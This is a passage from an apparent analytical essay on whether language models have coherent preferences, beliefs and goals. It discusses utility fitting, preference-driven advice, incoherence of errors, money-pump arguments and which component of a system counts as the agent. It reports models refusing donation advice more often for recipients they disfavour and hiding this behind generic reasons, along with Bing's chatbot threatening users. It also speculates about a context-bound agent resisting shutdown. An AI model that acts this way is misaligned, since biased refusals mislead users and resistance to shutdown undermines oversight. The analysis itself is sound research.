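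An observer can identify both the agent's ranking and its reading if the agent also never sees one menu as part of another when it isn't. Menus with a single option then reveal how the agent reads each option. In the example, an observer who offers only A gets B, and so discovers the misreading. With a language model, the observer could likewise ask it to describe or order each item on its own before asking it to choose. However, Kops and Tsakas's agent never chooses at random, and a language model that overlooks options in long menus would violate their assumption of monotonic reading.

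Benjamin Recht raises a more general doubt in *The Rationality of the Language Machines*. He argues that mathematical rationality requires unambiguous language, while natural language is always ambiguous and evolving. He accepts that a language model can write a program that makes choices by Bayesian rules. But most people ask a chatbot for advice and get an answer in ordinary language, which he considers closer to consulting a magic eight ball, a fortune-telling toy, than to doing a calculation.

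Nobody could predict 94% of the toy's answers, so the comparison with it goes too far. But ambiguity does limit what a fitted utility means. If "a flat near the station" could be on a quiet street or right beside the tracks, the utility doesn't describe a single option. A human adviser faces the same problem but can ask what the client means, which a model can't do in a forced choice between "A" and "B".

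### Predicting new behavior

According to the post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, utilities fitted to language models' answers assign much higher value to people from sub-Saharan Africa than to people from Western Europe. How much this matters depends on whether the utilities influence anything besides those answers.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with five leading models from two unnamed companies. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair of 72 possible recipients of donations, and calculated a rating for each recipient from its wins and losses. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and the two rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then compared the preferences with behavior in separate conversations:

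| Behavior | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing 100,000 dollars among 36 recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | More accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
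| Completing longer tasks with tools to benefit a recipient | No significant relation in any model |

The prompts never told the models to act on their preferences. However, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, so the correlations with advice are weak evidence that preferences predict new behavior. The first advice prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. In the August 2026 version, Slama and colleagues describe simulated users whose priorities matched or conflicted with the model's preferences, and all five models gave advice in line with their own preferences.

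The refusals are better evidence, because refusing is a different behavior from choosing. In three models, the stated reasons also varied with the model's preference for the recipient. When both the question and the refusal concerned recipients in the most preferred quarter, 96% to 99% of refusals described the donation as a personal decision, compared with 51% to 61% for the least preferred quarter. A user who sees only one refusal can't tell that the model would have been more willing to discuss another recipient.

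The effects on accuracy were very small. One model answered 88.9% of the reading questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. The experiment with longer tasks could not have detected an effect that small. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that require a few steps, each model made 1,325 attempts for its five favorite recipients and as many for its five least favorite. If attempts are independent and half of them succeed, a difference must be at least about four percentage points to be statistically significant.

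Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences on tasks, or that the preferences are shallow associations that never had much influence. Comparing versions of a model with more and less helpfulness training could separate these explanations. If the training suppresses the influence, preferences should affect tasks more in the versions with less helpfulness training.

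Other experiments found that preferences carry over only partly. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persisted for longer or shorter in a task that led to a donation depending on who would receive it. This is compatible with the results of Slama and colleagues, because a model can try for longer without succeeding more often. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. A negotiation is therefore a better test than a questionnaire of how hard a model will bargain for money.

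### Do errors in long tasks look like the pursuit of a goal?

A model that competently pursues an unintended goal should fail in much the same way each time, while a model without a stable goal may fail differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to ask which kind of failure becomes more common as tasks get longer and models get larger. They split errors into bias, which measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which measures how much single answers scatter around the average. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

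$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, the longer half was also much more incoherent than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar.

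This incoherence may cause long reasoning rather than result from it, since a model that has lost track of the problem may keep writing. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than smaller models' on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence, and that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

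However, the measure can rise because a model improves. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability p and the correct answer otherwise. With squared error, the squared bias is 2p² and the variance is 2p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is 1 − p. If the model improves from always wrong to wrong half the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5. This may explain part of the trend on hard questions, where larger models improved fastest.

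We also can't infer directly from this measure whether a model has goals. If a model picks one of several goals at random at the start of each attempt and pursues it competently, its errors have high variance even though every attempt is goal-directed. Errors can also have high bias without any hidden goal, for example when a model always misreads the same word.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As the transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent can't do this with an action it has already taken, such as sending a payment.

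All these tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training rewards matched them well. They warn that bias could dominate if developers reward the wrong thing. Their models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### Beliefs and desires

Many philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behavior. On this view, an agent can occasionally violate the axioms and still have both. Goldstein describes two ways this can happen. The agent may maximize utility apart from some noise, like an organism that picks the best option 95% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. Or it may maximize utility except where specific biases interfere, which is how psychologists often describe people.

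Goldstein argues that a language model's good and bad choices have the same explanation, which is that the output follows the token probabilities. On this view, the failures are not unexplained noise, because we know exactly why they happen. They also do not result from biases that distort an underlying tendency to maximize utility.

But this explanation applies to every output of every language model, so it can't show that a particular model lacks preferences. Similarly, an account of a person's neurons might explain all her choices without showing that she has no desires. A model's preferences may be part of the reason it gives "A" a probability of 90%.

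Some failures of language models also fit the two descriptions that Goldstein rejects. Sampling within a single prompt is mathematically equivalent to utility plus noise, and a constant advantage for the first option is a specific bias. His argument is more convincing for near-certain preference cycles between prompts, which neither noise nor a constant bias explains.

#### The ghost in the machine

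A model might have coherent beliefs and desires that its outputs don't express. To explore this, Goldstein imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can control only its token probabilities. The model still accepts bets that guarantee a loss, but the person might be choosing them so that their first letters spell "help".

He grants that such a ghost is possible but doubts that the internal states researchers have found are beliefs. They can, for example, train a classifier to read from a network's activations how likely a sentence is to be true, and its verdict sometimes differs from what the model writes. Goldstein has two objections to calling such a state a belief:

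- Beliefs cause actions only together with desires. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. In a language model, he argues, internal states lead to outputs without any desire in between.
- The resulting outputs lack the coherence that we expect of rational action.

Gilg and colleagues used an internal direction to change Gemma's choices between tasks. This is evidence against the first objection, because the direction plays at least part of the role of a desire. To show that it works together with beliefs, an experimenter would also have to vary how likely an action is to bring about the favored outcome, and check that the model's choices depend on both the direction and this likelihood.

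*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* examines how beliefs relate to actions in diagnosis problems and derives conditions under which the probabilities a model reports cannot be the beliefs it acts on. For instance, if a treatment's benefits and drawbacks are the same for every patient, an agent that maximizes expected utility treats everyone whose probability of illness is above some threshold. A model that treats a patient when it reports a 30% probability of illness, but not when it reports 60%, is therefore not acting on the probabilities it reports.

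Goldstein's second objection relies on his claim that incoherent outputs are unavoidable, which is too strong. The objection also has to account for the fact that people violate the axioms too. Many subjects chose a dominated pair of gambles in the experiments on choice bracketing, yet nobody doubts that they had desires. Goldstein himself suggests that a model might count as having beliefs and desires if it is coherent as often as people are. To apply this standard, researchers would have to ask people and models the same questions, which most experiments on models' coherence have not done.

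#### Do the norms of coherence apply?

A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether these norms apply to language models. Their answer depends on how developers train the model.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is a head chef when one is not. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state that improves the predictions is not defective, even if it represents the world falsely. They conclude that such states are not beliefs. They also see no reason to demand logical coherence from such a model, because the text it has to predict contains contradictions.

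Training that rewards true answers can give a language model beliefs. If the training selects internal states partly because they help the model answer truthfully, those states are defective when they are false, as beliefs are. The norm against contradictions then applies too, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. The same may hold for models that receive images from a camera or learn from text chosen for its truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that human raters reward answers they believe to be true, even when those answers are false.

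To measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p, they ask "Is it the case that p?" and compare the total probability of all affirmative answers, as(p), with that of all negative ones, ds(p):

$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

One formula for a model's degree of belief in a claim divides the probability that it agrees by the probability that it either agrees or disagrees. If the model agrees 60% of the time, disagrees 20% of the time and otherwise avoids the question, its degree of belief is 0.75. The formula doesn't work for a model that lies. Goldstein objects that a number calculated this way need not guide the model's actions as a belief would.

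Whether models meet the norms is a separate question. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger models updated more coherently on new evidence. These models had only been pretrained, so on Hofweber and colleagues' account they had no obligation to be coherent. In *AGM-Bench*, seven models usually accepted new information without contradicting themselves, but they changed unrelated beliefs. After several revisions, they often kept information that had been retracted in the prompt.

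Hofweber and colleagues' argument covers beliefs, not preferences. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, but a preference for A over B isn't true or false in the same sense. So the case for transitive preferences has to rest on something else, such as what an agent loses by violating transitivity.

### Will more capable systems become coherent?

One argument in AI safety predicts that advanced systems will maximize expected utility. If a system's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, a trader can exploit it with a money pump. Losing resources is bad for almost any goal, so according to the argument, a sufficiently capable system, or its developers, will remove the violations. Goldstein cites two philosophers who criticize this idea, Adam Bales in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and Elliott Thornley in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*.

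In the best-known theorem about expected utility, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks gambles by their expected utility for some utility function. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent that violates the axioms will lose anything. Showing that requires a separate money-pump argument for each axiom.

An agent can avoid a money pump while keeping its incomplete preferences. Suppose it prefers a job in Paris at 60,000 dollars to the same job at 59,000, but can't rank either against a job in Tokyo. It might swap the better Paris job for the Tokyo job, then swap that for the worse Paris job, and end up with a salary 1,000 dollars lower. It can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. Even so, no utility function describes its preferences. If having no preference meant equal utility,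 the Tokyo job would need the same utility as both Paris jobs, but those have different utilities because the agent prefers one to the other.

The rule requires a memory of earlier options, which the transcript can provide within one conversation. Across separate conversations, the model could follow the rule only if a program stored the rejected options and added them to each prompt. The same model can therefore be exploitable in one product but not in another.

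Pressure to avoid losses also makes systems more coherent only where losses occur and someone notices them. A company whose purchasing agent loses money in repeated trades will probably fix the problem, but it has no similar reason to remove a cycle in the agent's preferences among paintings. We should therefore expect capable systems to become coherent mainly in areas where incoherence causes noticeable losses. This is a weaker prediction than saying they will maximize one utility function in everything they do.

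The stronger prediction must also limit what the utility function can refer to. Every language model, when sampled, is soft-optimal for some reward over complete texts, so without such a limit the prediction rules out almost nothing.

Hägele and colleagues argue that systems that optimize one fixed objective form a set of measure zero among all dynamical systems, so making a system coherent will take considerable effort. This is a good argument against expecting exact optimization, but a system can closely approximate an optimizer without being one, just as a transformer can have transitive preferences without following one exact set of scores. Goldstein goes further and says that nothing like a language model can maximize expected utility, but his conclusion depends on the claim that such a system's choices must be incoherent.

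### Which part would be the agent?

Since a model's choices can be consistent within each conversation but not between conversations, whether they count as coherent depends on what we treat as the agent. There are at least four candidates, and they lead to different predictions:

| Candidate | Later choices in one conversation | A fresh conversation with the same persona | A fresh conversation with another persona |
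|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Follow one ranking | Same ranking | Same ranking |
| One context | Follow from the earlier choices | Ranking may differ | Ranking may differ |
| A persona | Follow one ranking while the persona lasts | Same ranking | Ranking may differ |
| Competing orderings | Vary from choice to choice | Same choice rates | No prediction unless the persona changes the weight of each ordering |

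In Slama and colleagues' experiment, the rankings carried over to separate conversations, which is evidence against treating each context as a completely new agent. But the experiment did not vary the persona, so either a stable persona or stable preferences in the weights could explain the results. When Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play an evil character, its ranking of harmful and harmless tasks reversed. This is evidence against a single ranking in the weights, though the weights may still contain a shared mechanism that computes different preferences for different personas.

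Competing preference orderings explain some choice data better than a single ordering, but they can't explain cycles in which the model makes each choice almost every time. If a model draws one ordering at the start of a conversation and keeps it, this account is also hard to distinguish from one in which the agent belongs to the context.

An experimenter could edit transcripts to test whether the persona or the weights are the better candidate for the agent. She would first measure how a model usually ranks the options under each of two personas, then replace its first choice in a conversation with the opposite one. If its later choices follow the replacement, the context has a strong influence. If they return to each persona's usual ranking, and the two rankings differ, the persona is the better candidate. If they return to the same ranking under both personas, the weights are the better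 candidate.

Whether an AI system would have a reason to resist being shut down also depends on which candidate is the agent. Goldstein reasons that if the weights are the agent, it loses little when a conversation ends, because it will have the same goals in the next one. An agent tied to the context can't count on its goals carrying over and might treat the end of its conversation as a kind of death. By the same reasoning, a persona would lose little if the next conversation restored it.

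This reasoning assumes that a context agent cares about what happens after its conversation ends. A model that has consistently chosen the cheaper of two flights has shown a preference for cheaper flights, but it has not shown that it cares whether the model will have the same preference in later conversations.

In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, because long ones had led it to threaten users. Goldstein suggests another reason that short conversations may be safer. A model's preferences could settle as a conversation gets longer, and people could then no longer use money pumps to control it.

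For someone who delegates purchases to a language model, it is often most useful to treat the whole deployed system as the agent, including the weights, instructions, stored memory and decoding method. Changing any of these can change what the system buys. If a company tests a model with its default prompt and then deploys it with a new persona and a summary of past orders, it has tested a different agent from the one that will make its purchases.
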